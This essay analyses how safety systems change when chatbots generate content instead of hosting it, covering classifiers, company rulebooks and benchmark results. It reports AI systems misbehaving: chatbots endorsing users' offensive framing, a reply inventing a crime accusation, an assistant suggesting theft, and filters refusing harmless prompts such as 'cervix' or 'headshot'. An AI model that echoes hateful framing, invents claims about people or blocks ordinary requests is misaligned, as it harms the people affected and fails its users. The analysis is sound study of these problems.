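# How moving from hosting content to generating it changes what safety systems must detect

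## What changes when the system writes the content

Content moderation is the work of deciding which material an online service will carry. It developed around hosting services such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which store or relay content that other people made. Chatbots and image generators produce the content themselves in reply to a request. Gahntz (2023) observed in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that a person may prompt the text, but an algorithm composes it. The same distinction underlies host protection, the legal rules that shield a company from liability for content other people supplied.

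A host fails when it leaves a hateful post online. A chatbot can fail by writing the hateful sentence itself, agreeing with a user who wrote it, or adding an accusation the user didn't ask for to a letter. Safety systems designed for posts catch only some of these failures, and which ones depends largely on how much of the exchange they check.

### How a hosting platform moderates

On a hosting platform, the unit of moderation is the post, which is a text, picture or video with an author and an audience. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team describes four layers at which a platform like Facebook can act on a post: inventory (the stock of posts), ranking (which posts come first), recommendations (what the platform pushes to people who did not choose it) and advertising. The platform intervenes more readily where it chooses what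 people see and where the audience could be large. New safety teams tend to start by checking each post when its author submits it, before anyone else reads it, which practitioners call "guarding all writes".

A platform can keep a post up, take it down, or leave it up and rank it lower, and the layers exist partly for that last option. The essay treats the decision as always binary, a post staying up or coming down. That is the decision people fight over, and companies have largely automated it. Classifiers, models that sort content into categories, now determine whether content stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The categories come from a harm taxonomy, a list with definitions of what the company judges harmful.

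The decision is based on several signals, most obviously the content. Early classifiers looked directly at words and images, and the Forum AI author recalls that people quickly got round them with misspelt slurs, text embedded in pictures and coded terms that changed from week to week.

A platform can also match a new upload against material that someone has already identified. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and looks it up in a shared database. Technology companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to pool such hashes, but only after Islamic State material had been online for years, as Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* recounts. Matching takes little computation and makes few mistakes, but it can't detect material that nobody has identified yet.

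Platforms that host content can also use account behaviour as a signal. According to the Forum AI piece, a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and rely on how fast and in what pattern accounts reshare it. Coordinated amplification is harder to disguise than a slur. Finally, any reader can help detect harmful posts by reporting them.

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for this work since about 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, and are now moving to large language models. At Meta, these models now handle about half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta reports that in its own tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10%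 more violations, but some of its employees think the change is happening too quickly. If these figures are roughly right, content is a much better signal than it was when safety teams turned to behaviour instead. That matters for chatbots, where content is most of the signal that remains.

### What is missing in a private chat

The Forum AI author writes, "There is no post to take down." The model generates each reply seconds before one person reads it. The same model supplies the material, selects it and suggests what to ask for next, so these are no longer separate layers.

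Hash matching loses most of its use when the system writes the content. It still works on a picture that the user uploads, but a newly written paragraph has no earlier copy in any database. There are also no resharing patterns to detect, since nobody reshares anything inside a one-to-one conversation. Account activity still provides some behavioural evidence, and the Forum AI author notes that OpenAI and Anthropic look for coordinated activity across users and draw on user feedback. Users can still report a response with a thumbs-down button, but only the person who made the request can press it, and a user who is pleased that the chatbot agreed has no reason to complain.

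Timing changes as well. A host can hold a post back, or remove it a day later, before most of its eventual audience has seen it. The Forum AI author says most chatbot teams display the reply while the output check is still running, because they expect nearly all replies to be fine. When one isn't, the user, who is its whole audience, may already have read it.

It is also less clear what unit a safety system should judge, because a single chat message often means little without the ones before it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) tested this by sending models the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier turns. It reports a materially different answer in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. A language model judged the differences, and a material difference could be as innocent as another brand in a product recommendation, so the figure measures dependence on context, not harm.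 It is still a good reason to judge the whole conversation.

In exchange, the company gains control over the author, because it can retrain a model, whereas a host cannot retrain its users. In 2023, Gahntz listed this as one of several points at which a company can moderate generated content, along with added filters and restrictions on use. The Forum AI author argues that training deserves most of the investment, with input checks supplying context about what the person wants and output checks catching the rare failure. Heavy filtering of inputs, in this author's view, merely moves the old dispute over take-downs to a new place. Gahntz describes an episode that supports this complaint. The image generator Midjourney for a time refused any prompt containing certain anatomical words, so typing "cervix" produced no picture.

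The essay offers experience but no measurements, and its author has a stake in the conclusion. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Forum AI is a start-up that evaluates AI models, and the essay places the company's own work mostly in the training layer. The author's approach also relies on binary decisions more than the essay suggests. The author prefers asking "What should it say?" to asking what the rules permit, and adopts a colleague Robbie Goldfarb's idea of a range of replies that qualified experts would find reasonable. But a person or classifier still has to decide whether a given reply falls within that range, and needs a description of what can go wrong to do so.

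### One request and three replies

A user might write, "My neighbours are vermin. Help me write them a note about the noise." The request is ordinary, but it opens with an insult. The system could reply in at least three ways.

Reply A is a civil note that mentions the music, asks the neighbours to turn it down after ten and offers a phone number. Reply B makes the same request but opens by telling the neighbours that nobody should have to live beside vermin. Reply C is polite throughout, but it states that the neighbours are selling drugs from their flat, which the user never mentioned, and suggests posting the note in a public neighbourhood group.

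Reply B is an example of echoing, in which a reply adopts or endorses the harmful framing in the user's message, even if it doesn't repeat the harmful word. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "yea-sayer" effect, after the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which turned users' phrases back on them. The paper's example is "I agree with you!", which is harmless on its own but harmful in reply to a hateful statement. A reply that advises the user to leave "vermin" out of the note is not echoing, because it repeats the word but rejects the framing.

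Early chatbots learned from people to agree with offensive comments. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, each add a reply to 2,000 Reddit threads, then paid crowd workers to label who was offensive and who agreed with whom. Human commenters agreed with about 42% of the offensive comments they answered and 13% of the safe ones. The researchers suspect that people mostly leave an offensive comment alone unless they share its view. The models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Both had learned to continue internet text and had little of the training that today's assistants receive, so these rates don't describe current systems. The study's distinction between replies that are offensive in themselves and replies that are offensive only because of what they agree with still applies.

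Reply C shows unrequested elaboration, meaning harmful content that the user's message neither contained nor asked for. This overlaps with what Dinan and colleagues called the "instigator" effect, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down in 2016 for producing offensive language. Their term is broader because it covers any harmful content a system produces, whether or not the user wanted it. Adding something the user never mentioned is not itself a fault. Reply A does so with its ten o'clock limit, and a chatbot that added nothing would be useless.

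All three notes are co-authored, meaning that a person and a system each contributed part of the wording or substance. In reply A this is harmless. In reply C the user supplied the target and the hostility, and the system supplied the allegation. If the user now adds a flat number and posts the note, the result is worse than either contribution alone. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a dispute among philosophers over whether it counts as the user's own speech.

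Once posted, the note is hosted content again. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 social media platforms and found that 25 spell out how their existing rules apply to AI-generated posts; the general rules still apply at the other 15. The platform receives only the finished note, so it has no record of whether the user or the chatbot added the mention of drug dealing. The chatbot's maker cannot see the flat number.

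### What each classifier receives

Here $x$ is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and $y$ is the reply. An input classifier, $f(x)$, scores the conversation before the reply. An output classifier, $g(y)$, scores the reply alone. An exchange classifier, $h(x, y)$, scores the reply in its full conversational context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense.

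Replies A, B and C all answer the same $x$, so the input classifier gives them the same score. It may flag "vermin" and block a reasonable complaint about noise, or it may let the message through, along with whatever the model then writes. Improving the classifier doesn't change this, because $f(x)$ does not depend on $y$.

The output classifier has a fair chance of catching reply B because the insult is in the text. It would have less chance if the chatbot had only told the user "You're right about them" before drafting a civil note. It fails on reply C because a second user, who wrote that the neighbours were selling drugs and asked for a note about it, could receive exactly the same $y$. The system would then be passing on the user's claim, whereas in reply C it invented the claim. Since $g(y)$ is identical in both cases, any output classifier meant to detect invention gets at least one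 of them wrong. If it flagged every accusation of crime, it would obstruct people with something real to report.

Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the reply with the request. If the user mentioned the drug dealing six messages earlier, a classifier that receives only the last message will wrongly label the accusation as invented. Even with the earlier messages, the comparison can show that the claim came from the system, but not whether it is false.

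Terms in the field are loose enough to hide this difference. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses "output guardrails" for classifiers that receive the query and the response as a pair, which are exchange classifiers in the sense above. A classifier that receives both texts may still not compare them, because it learns the distinctions its training labels mark. The usual labels, as *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes them, record whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply declines or complies. The last of these keeps a safe refusal from counting as a violation. None of them records whether the reply endorsed the user's framing, or where an accusation came from.

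*Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) was an early work that targeted agreement separately from toxicity. It treats toxicity as a property of a reply regardless of context, and stance, meaning support for or opposition to an earlier remark, as dependent on context. Its method reduced replies that supported an offensive remark, but it did not cover sarcasm or indirect phrasing.

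### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well each of these classifiers works. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all harmful items}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all items flagged}}$$

If 100 of 10,000 replies contain an invented accusation and a classifier flags 160 replies, 80 of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 50%. Half its flags are wrong even though it flags fewer than 1% of the harmless replies. If invented accusations were ten times rarer and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 9%. Precision measured on a test set rich in harmful examples is therefore weak evidence of precision in ordinary use.

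Published figures often measure something other than recall, the share of all harmful content that a system finds. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that AI did more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech takedowns, according to testimony quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. That figure is a share of the posts Facebook removed. If Facebook had removed 100 of 1,000 hateful posts, and AI had found 96 of those 100, the statement would have been true but the AI's recall would have been 9.6%. Measuring recall requires an estimate of what everyone missed. That estimate is harder to get for private chats, because no wider audience sees the missed content, so someone has to sample conversations and label them.

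It is difficult to label a failure that lies in the relation between two texts. Baheti and colleagues trained classifiers on their Reddit threads and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. The best scored 0.71 at detecting offensive comments, but none scored above 0.39 at detecting agreement between any two comments in a thread. Part of the gap arises because agreeing pairs were about a tenth as common as neutral ones. The human labellers also disagreed more about stance than about offence, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.22 and 0.42 respectively (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Classifiers have improved greatly since 2021, but even with a stronger model, people would still disagree about some of the correct labels.

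Written rules show what companies tell a detector to look for, and tests measure how well it does so on selected examples. Conversation logs give some idea of how often the failures occur in use. Experiments can isolate a reply's effect on the reader. Incident records and court rulings document particular cases but don't show how common they are. Philosophical argument addresses who is responsible for the note, a question that failure rates would not settle.

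## What written rules and harm categories tell a detector to look for

The people who label a classifier's training examples follow written rules, and they can record only the failures those rules name. The oldest rulebooks govern posts. The rulebooks companies later wrote for chatbots take most of their categories from these, but add a few rules that would make no sense for a service that only hosts content.

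### Meta's rules for posts and for chatbots

Meta has had both kinds. Its Community Standards govern what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, including content made with AI. They define hateful conduct as a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Unsupported comparisons of such groups' inborn intelligence count as attacks. The same words can stay up if the poster makes clear that they are condemning or reporting someone else's speech, so a moderator has to judge the poster's purpose as well as the words.

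Meta wrote separate internal standards for its chatbots, in a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters obtained and described in August 2025. Staff and contractors used its examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies when they built and trained the chatbots. The standards allowed romantic conversation with children. They also allowed a chatbot to write, at a user's request, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Posting that paragraph on Facebook would have broken the Community Standards. A chatbot could also write false claims about a real person if the text labeled them as false. Reuters gave the example of an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection.

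Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples involving children were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them. According to Reuters, Meta had not revised other passages the reporters had asked about.

A company may be holding its own software to a looser standard than its users because only the person who asked for the text sees it in a chat, and the rules for posts apply as soon as that person publishes it. This reasoning fails when the user is the person at risk, as a child is. It is also a poor defence of the disclaimer rule, since the user can delete the disclaimer before posting the article.

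### Categories that describe a speaker and categories that describe an answer

OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores any text they submit. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes its output as a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. Most of the categories, such as harassment, hate, sexual content and violence, would suit a social network equally well. Some have a more serious subcategory, such as threats.

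The self-harm labels are different in that one, self-harm/intent, applies when a speaker is harming themselves or means to, while another, self-harm/instructions, applies to text that explains how to do it. Intent appears mainly in users' messages, where the right response is usually to offer help and blocking the message could do harm. Instructions matter most in what the chatbot writes. A developer who runs the service on both sides of a conversation has to record which side each score came from, because the category names don't show it.

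Saglam and Kalogerias use the service to measure how harmful a model's reply is, taking the highest score in any category, $\max_c s_c(y)$, where $s_c(y)$ is the score of reply $y$ in category $c$. They argue that a detector must examine the reply because a polite answer with no swear words can still contain detailed instructions for a crime. But a single maximum doesn't distinguish intent from instructions, and a careful reply that repeats a distressed user's words might wrongly score high because of those words. The service also has no category for agreement, so a reply that says only "You're right about them" should score close to zero.

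MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, designed its AILuminate safety benchmark around replies. The first full version, from December 2024, has twelve hazard categories. Broadly, graders mark a reply as violating if it enables, encourages or endorses one of these hazards. "Enables" covers facilitation, meaning help that makes a harmful act materially easier to carry out. "Endorses" covers echoing, at least where the user's framing falls under one of the twelve hazards, so graders have to read the prompt as well as the reply. However, the hate category concerns protected characteristics, so a reply that calls noisy neighbours vermin would probably pass.

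Some companies use one list of harm categories for both what users might enter and what a system might generate. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) does this with 25 categories of harmful content. A shared list makes it easy to run the same checks on input and output, but you can't tell from the label alone whether a person or a machine wrote the offending text.

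### Text the user supplied and text the model adds

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. One of its rules depends on whether harmful material came from the user or the model, a distinction that a host doesn't need to make because all its material comes from users. Even if the model would refuse to write a harmful text itself, it should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify, format, correct the grammar of, or otherwise transform or analyse such text when the user has pasted it in or uploaded it. The model should "only output material drawn from the user's own input", without adding disallowed content or refining dangerous details.

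OpenAI sets the limits fairly tightly:

- The user has to include the text itself, so a link or a title isn't enough.
- The model may not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, or clarify or correct instructions that someone intends to use for harm.
- A good cause, such as research, doesn't allow the model to supply new disallowed material.
- The exception covers information and not actions, so the model can't carry out a forbidden act because someone has called it a translation.

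According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, excluded all sexual content involving minors from the exception.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. In another, a user asks for the mayor of Toronto's personal mobile number, and the model should decline. Both replies could contain a private phone number, so telling them apart also requires an exchange classifier, which must receive the upload as well.

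The justification is that the model adds little marginal risk, because the user already has the text and older software can translate it or correct its spelling. OpenAI also points out that content moderators need to classify and annotate unpleasant material. The marginal-risk argument applies better to the risk of someone possessing a text than to the harm the text does when it reaches someone. A user who has a threat translated into a language the victim reads learns nothing new, but the victim can now understand the threat. The boundary between permitted and forbidden help is also sometimes hard to draw. Correcting the grammar of garbled instructions may well make them clearer, and two careful labellers could disagree about whether the model had corrected the grammar or clarified the instructions.

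The rule is also narrower than it first looks because it restricts only the addition of *disallowed* content. When the chatbot writing the noise complaint added an accusation that the neighbours were selling drugs, it broke this rule only if some other rule disallows such an accusation. OpenAI lists false and damaging information about a person under "execution errors", alongside wrong medication doses, so it treats an invented accusation as a mistake in doing the task. A detector built from the list of forbidden content could therefore miss it.

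The Spec covers echoing mostly through examples. In one, a user complains of hating a coworker who types slowly. The acceptable reply says that sounds frustrating, and the unacceptable one makes a sarcastic joke about the coworker. The rule bans gratuitous abuse of individuals unless someone explicitly asks for it, so a balding professor who asks for a roast should get one. Both users and developers can override this default, so a classifier that enforces it needs to see the developer's instructions as well as the user's messages. Otherwise it will flag jokes in a comedy app whose developer has allowed them.

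In another example, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The compliant and violating answers both print the same antisemitic slogan, but the compliant one identifies it as propaganda and explains what is dehumanising about it, while the violating one passes it on as a common saying of the time. Meta's rules for posts make the same distinction between using hateful words and quoting them critically. Under OpenAI's rules, a disclaimer alone doesn't make an answer compliant. Another violating answer begins by disowning the views of Islamic State and then supplies a recruitment pamphlet.

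The closest thing to a rule about co-authorship is an example in which a user wants a flat-share advertisement asking for someone fun and active, and "no white people". The model should write the advertisement but leave out the racial exclusion. If the user asks for "no parents" instead, the model should include that. So the model writes most of the text and omits the part of the user's request that it could not have written itself. If the user had pasted in a finished advertisement and asked only for a spelling check, the rule on transforming text might allow the model to leave the racial exclusion in.

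OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version added examples in which the model acknowledges the feelings of users with delusions or mania without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. A revision in August 2026 clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes concern echoing, although OpenAI doesn't use the word. The latest version, which OpenAI introduced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the document around five values.

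In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Two of the changes he describes bear on authorship. The list of risks now sorts harms by who started them, separating failures that originate with the model from harmful instructions by users or developers and from manipulation by third parties. Under the new text, the model can also tell a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to them.

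### What nobody asked for

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. An output is instructed if a user or developer explicitly asked for it, and uninstructed if the model produced it on its own judgement. Anthropic also treats harm that the model causes directly as worse than harm that comes about through someone else's free choice.

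Anthropic compares the model to human professionals. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a class to someone who later became a burglar. Anthropic adds that all four people may have done something wrong, so an instruction reduces the model's responsibility without removing it.

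Hosts have no equivalent distinction, since nobody instructs Facebook to compose a post. Nobody asked the chatbot for the invented drug accusation, so the model has to meet the higher standard whether or not the accusation fits a forbidden category.

OpenAI's rule on transformations and Anthropic's distinction can give different results, because OpenAI's depends on who supplied the material and Anthropic's on whether anyone requested it. Suppose the user writes, "Invent something that will get them evicted." The model makes up any accusation in the reply, so the exception for transforming text does not apply. But the user did ask for it, so Anthropic's distinction counts slightly in its favour (other parts of the constitution would count heavily against it). Now suppose the user complains that the neighbours are vermin, asks for a note about the noise, and gets a note with "vermin" in it.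 The user supplied the word but never asked for it to go in the note. A detector for echoing and unrequested elaboration would need to record, for each harmful passage, who supplied the material and whether anyone requested it.

Recording the second one is difficult because people make open-ended requests. "Make it stronger" could cover a firmer tone, a legal threat or an allegation, depending on the reader. Labellers would have to decide what a request reasonably includes, and the constitution leaves this to the model's judgement instead of giving a test.

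### Categories that matter mainly when the system is the writer

Some harms that are marginal concerns for a host become central when the system writes the text itself. People also post content that causes these harms, but a host can usually treat the poster as the source and wait for a complaint.

- **Invented claims about real people.** AILuminate has a defamation category, and OpenAI's "execution errors" cover similar ground. A human accuser may have evidence, or at least a reason for the accusation. A model that has made one up has neither, and its tone gives no hint of that.
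- **Unqualified professional advice.** AILuminate includes a category for specialised advice, meaning medical, legal or financial advice. In the October 2025 Spec, a good reply about a gas leak suggests leaving the area and calling the emergency services or the gas supplier, and mentions that the assistant isn't a trained professional. The bad reply sends the user to look for the main valve in the basement.
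- **Reproduced copyrighted text.** A host responds to notices from rights holders. A model can reproduce a song from its training data without anyone uploading a copy, so OpenAI has its models decline to give full lyrics and offer to discuss the themes.
- **Assembled personal information.** OpenAI has its models withhold private details about people even when they are available somewhere online. In one example a user wants the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees. The violating reply is a plan for scraping networking sites, guessing email addresses and testing which ones bounce, and no single piece of that need be secret.
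- **Reinforced delusions.** A model that agrees with a user's false belief may write nothing that would look harmful in a post, and the damage depends on the state of the person reading it.

Copyright is the only category where detection is close to searching for matching text. Detecting the others depends on whether a claim is true, what the user relied on or how the user was feeling, and the reply may contain none of that information. Adding a category to a taxonomy is much easier than building a classifier that can apply it.

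The table shows what people or classifiers judge under each document, and whether the document covers the three ways a reply can go wrong in relation to its request.

| Document | What is judged | Echoing | Unrequested elaboration | Co-authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Standards | The post, whoever or whatever wrote it | Only if the post itself breaks a rule | No | No |
| Meta's chatbot standards, as Reuters described them in August 2025 | The reply, against sample prompts | No general rule reported | No general rule reported | No general rule reported |
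| OpenAI's moderation categories | Message or reply, whichever the developer submits | Only if the reply repeats harmful wording | Only if the addition fits a category | No |
| AILuminate, first full version | The reply, read with its prompt | Yes, where the reply endorses a listed hazard | Only if the addition fits a category | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Both | Partly, through rules on abuse and false beliefs | Partly, by barring new disallowed material | Partly, through the rule on transforming text |
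| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Both | Partly, through its guidance against flattery | Yes, by a higher standard for uninstructed output | Partly, by weighing who causes the harm |

### What product policies contain and what users complain about

The rules that bind ordinary users are in each product's terms of service and usage policies. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected these in late 2024 for 14 American text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The moderation rules were spread over 44 web pages and covered harmful content, violations of other people's rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent material, which are close to the categories social networks use. Unlike the networks, the companies gave little explanation for why they moderate beyond general statements about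 safety and responsible development.

Thirteen of the products had explicit rules about output and ten had them about input, and these mostly repeated the same prohibitions. ChatGPT's terms defined input and output "collectively" as "Content". This lets one list of prohibitions cover both, but it doesn't distinguish what a user brought to the conversation from what the system added.

The policies place almost all responsibility on the user. Twelve of the 14 made users liable for what they typed, what the system produced and what happened to that output afterwards, and 13 disclaimed any guarantee that the output would be safe. Taken literally, such terms would make the user answerable for the drug accusation in the note before the user had read it. Eight policies also forbade users to pass off output as human work.

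Users have few ways to object. Five of the policies explained how to report harmful output in general, six explained how to make a copyright complaint, and five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action. Most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, so they didn't help someone whose prompt or picture had been removed.

For the second half of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums, covering six of the products, by keyword and found 5,185 posts. They kept the 1,123 about moderation during creative tasks, such as writing fiction or making pictures, and read a random sample of 130 along with the 3,839 comments on them. Users of all six products described filters that stopped obvious pornography, scams and hate speech. They also complained that moderation ignored the creative purpose of a request, for instance by treating violence in a fantasy story as a threat.

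False alarms and inconsistency each came up for five of the six products. An image generator rejected the word "headshot" in one user's request for a portrait. Another user couldn't get a picture of Batman and Catwoman marrying but could get one of Nightwing and Starfire. One person reported waiting five months to recover a banned account. According to the University of Chicago, where the research took place, the team recommends warnings instead of blocks where possible.

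These complaints don't measure how often filters fail. People who post about moderation are usually unhappy with it, and search terms such as "censor" and "ban" favor unhappy posts. Only seven of the posts found were about Perplexity. The method is also bad at finding echoing, because pleased users rarely report it.

Some users found that a harmless prompt could produce an image that the filter blocked, because the generator had added something they never asked for. One user requested pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four images. If the filter was right, the generator had added forbidden material that the user hadn't requested. Users of some products worried that these blocked images counted towards a ban.

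### Whether companies apply their rules

All these documents record what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the October 2026 version repeats this admission, and that only actual use can show how closely the models comply. OpenAI has been testing adherence to the Spec's principles since around the time it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), but it is checking its own work against its own rules. At Meta, Stone conceded to Reuters that the company had enforced its ban on romantic chats with minors inconsistently.

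Companies sometimes publish refusal counts as evidence. Gao and colleagues cite one such count, in which ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election. The count is good evidence that a rule was in force, but we can't estimate recall from it because nobody has published the number of similar requests that succeeded.

Users can't find out by asking the chatbot either. People on Reddit reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini always gave a reason for a blocked request, but that the reasons made no sense. The person with the fox sketches also asked, and ChatGPT replied that it didn't know.

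## Tests of classifiers and of training that judges the answer

Unlike a refusal count, a test can show how much harmful material a company's filters miss, because the researchers decide beforehand which items are harmful. Most published tests are of classifiers, which check what a user or a model has written and leave the model unchanged. Since 2025 researchers have also tested a kind of training that rewards a model for the safety of its answers.

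### Separating the user from the assistant

In 2023, a developer who wanted to screen a chatbot's conversations could start with tools for moderating online posts. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools fell short because they enforced a fixed policy and ran on small models. The tools also didn't distinguish the risk a user poses from the risk an assistant poses, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it.

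Meta's replacement, Llama Guard, is a single language model that can assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. The developer specifies which to assess and lists the harm categories to apply. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe under the category of criminal planning. The reply is also a clear case of unrequested elaboration, since the user asked about buying.

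Llama Guard is an exchange classifier, since it receives the conversation along with the reply. One of its rules can't be applied to the reply alone. When someone says they mean to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive".

Meta's red team, which usually looks for ways a system can fail, labelled 13,997 pairs of a prompt and a reply for the project. They marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies as unsafe, so at least 678 pairs, about 5%, must have had a safe prompt and an unsafe reply. Even a perfect input classifier would let all of those through. The researchers deliberately had a model write a mix of cooperative and refusing replies, so the 5% isn't a failure rate for chatbots in use.

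A classifier that recognises only harm can't tell a useful reply from a needless refusal. In an example from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Giving the command and refusing to help with violence are both harmless replies, but only the first is useful. The paper's classifier therefore judges refusal as a separate task, alongside harm in the prompt and harm in the reply.

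On a test full of such misleading prompts, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 for detecting harmful replies. When the researchers treated its "safe" verdicts as refusals, it scored only 64.1 for detecting refusals, below the 71.0 scored by a simple list of refusal phrases. WildGuard scored 94.7 on harmful replies and 92.8 on refusals.

People also find some of these judgements harder than others. Three annotators labelled each pair in WildGuard's main test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is again perfect), was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harm in the prompt and 0.50 for harm in the reply, which is the judgement output moderation depends on. The researchers settled the labels by majority vote, so a classifier's score doesn't show how many of its errors people would dispute.

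### Measuring what the system added

None of these labels records whether the harm in a reply goes beyond the harm in the request. For images, Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, supplied a definition. If $t$ is the text prompt, $i$ the image and $H$ a score for one kind of harm, then harm amplification occurs when

$$H(i) > H(t) + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a margin that each company sets for its own product. With the prompt "Person venting frustration", for example, the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a picture with a splatter of blood.

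The difficulty lies in comparing the two scores, since 0.4 from a text classifier needn't mean the same as 0.4 from an image classifier. The Google researchers tried three ways round this:

- They sorted 497,157 prompts into five bands by text score, generated four images for each prompt, and set a threshold for each band near the 95th percentile of its image scores. An image counts as amplified if it scores unusually high for prompts of that band.
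- They divided text scores and image scores into the same five bands and counted an image as amplified if it fell in a higher band than its prompt. This needs well-matched classifiers but no extra data.
- They used CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in one mathematical space, and measured whether the image lay closer than the prompt to words such as "nude" or "blood". This needs no safety classifier at all.

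The percentile method flags roughly one in twenty of the images used to set its thresholds, regardless of the generator's quality. A company that recalculated the thresholds for each new model would therefore never see that rate improve.

Five or six trained raters judged 1,125 prompts and images to check the methods, using data from a public contest to find failures in image generators. Comparing bands worked best overall. Its precision was 91.0% and its recall 95.0% for sexual content, but only 70.8% and 55.4% for violence. In the same data, generators added sexual content significantly more often to pictures of women than to pictures of men, but there was no such difference for violence. The prompt "black gay man" produced a sexualised picture. Changing the word for race made little difference, but changing the word for sexual orientation made the result considerably less sexualised.

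Harm amplification is close to unrequested elaboration, but it is less useful for text because it compares amounts of harm. If a user calls the neighbours vermin and the reply does too, the difference in harm is zero, so the measure never detects echoing. A hostile message might also score as high as a reply that invents an accusation of drug dealing, even though the accusation is new. When users ask for changes to an uploaded photograph, as they have with xAI's chatbot Grok, the score for the request would have to cover the photograph as well as the words.

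### Current results for text

In tests published in 2026, the best text classifiers caught about 95% of clearly harmful material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised classifiers and others general models instructed to act as moderators. It tested input moderation on 1,400 requests and output moderation on 1,300 pairs of a request and a reply, with 300 harmless examples in each set.

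Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised classifier, flagged 94.9% of the harmful requests and 95.8% of the harmful replies, had no false alarms, and took less than 0.2 seconds each time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 95.4% of the harmful replies, also with no false alarms, but took 1.12 seconds. Ministral 3B, a small general model, had the highest detection rate for replies, at 96.1%, but also flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. The differences in detection between these three models were not statistically significant.

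The test conditions were favourable, with no borderline cases, long conversations or real traffic. A model with few restrictions wrote all the replies, and a second model paraphrased them, which tended to strip out hedges and make the harm plainer. One author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. Zero false alarms among 300 harmless items is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

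The researchers added the paraphrasing after an early run in which a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin, with about 97% detection. They were suspicious of the result because another Mistral model had written the synthetic examples. After paraphrasing, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A classifier can apparently detect the style of a related model as well as the harm, so a company that tests a moderator on text from its own chatbot may overestimate how well it detects harm.

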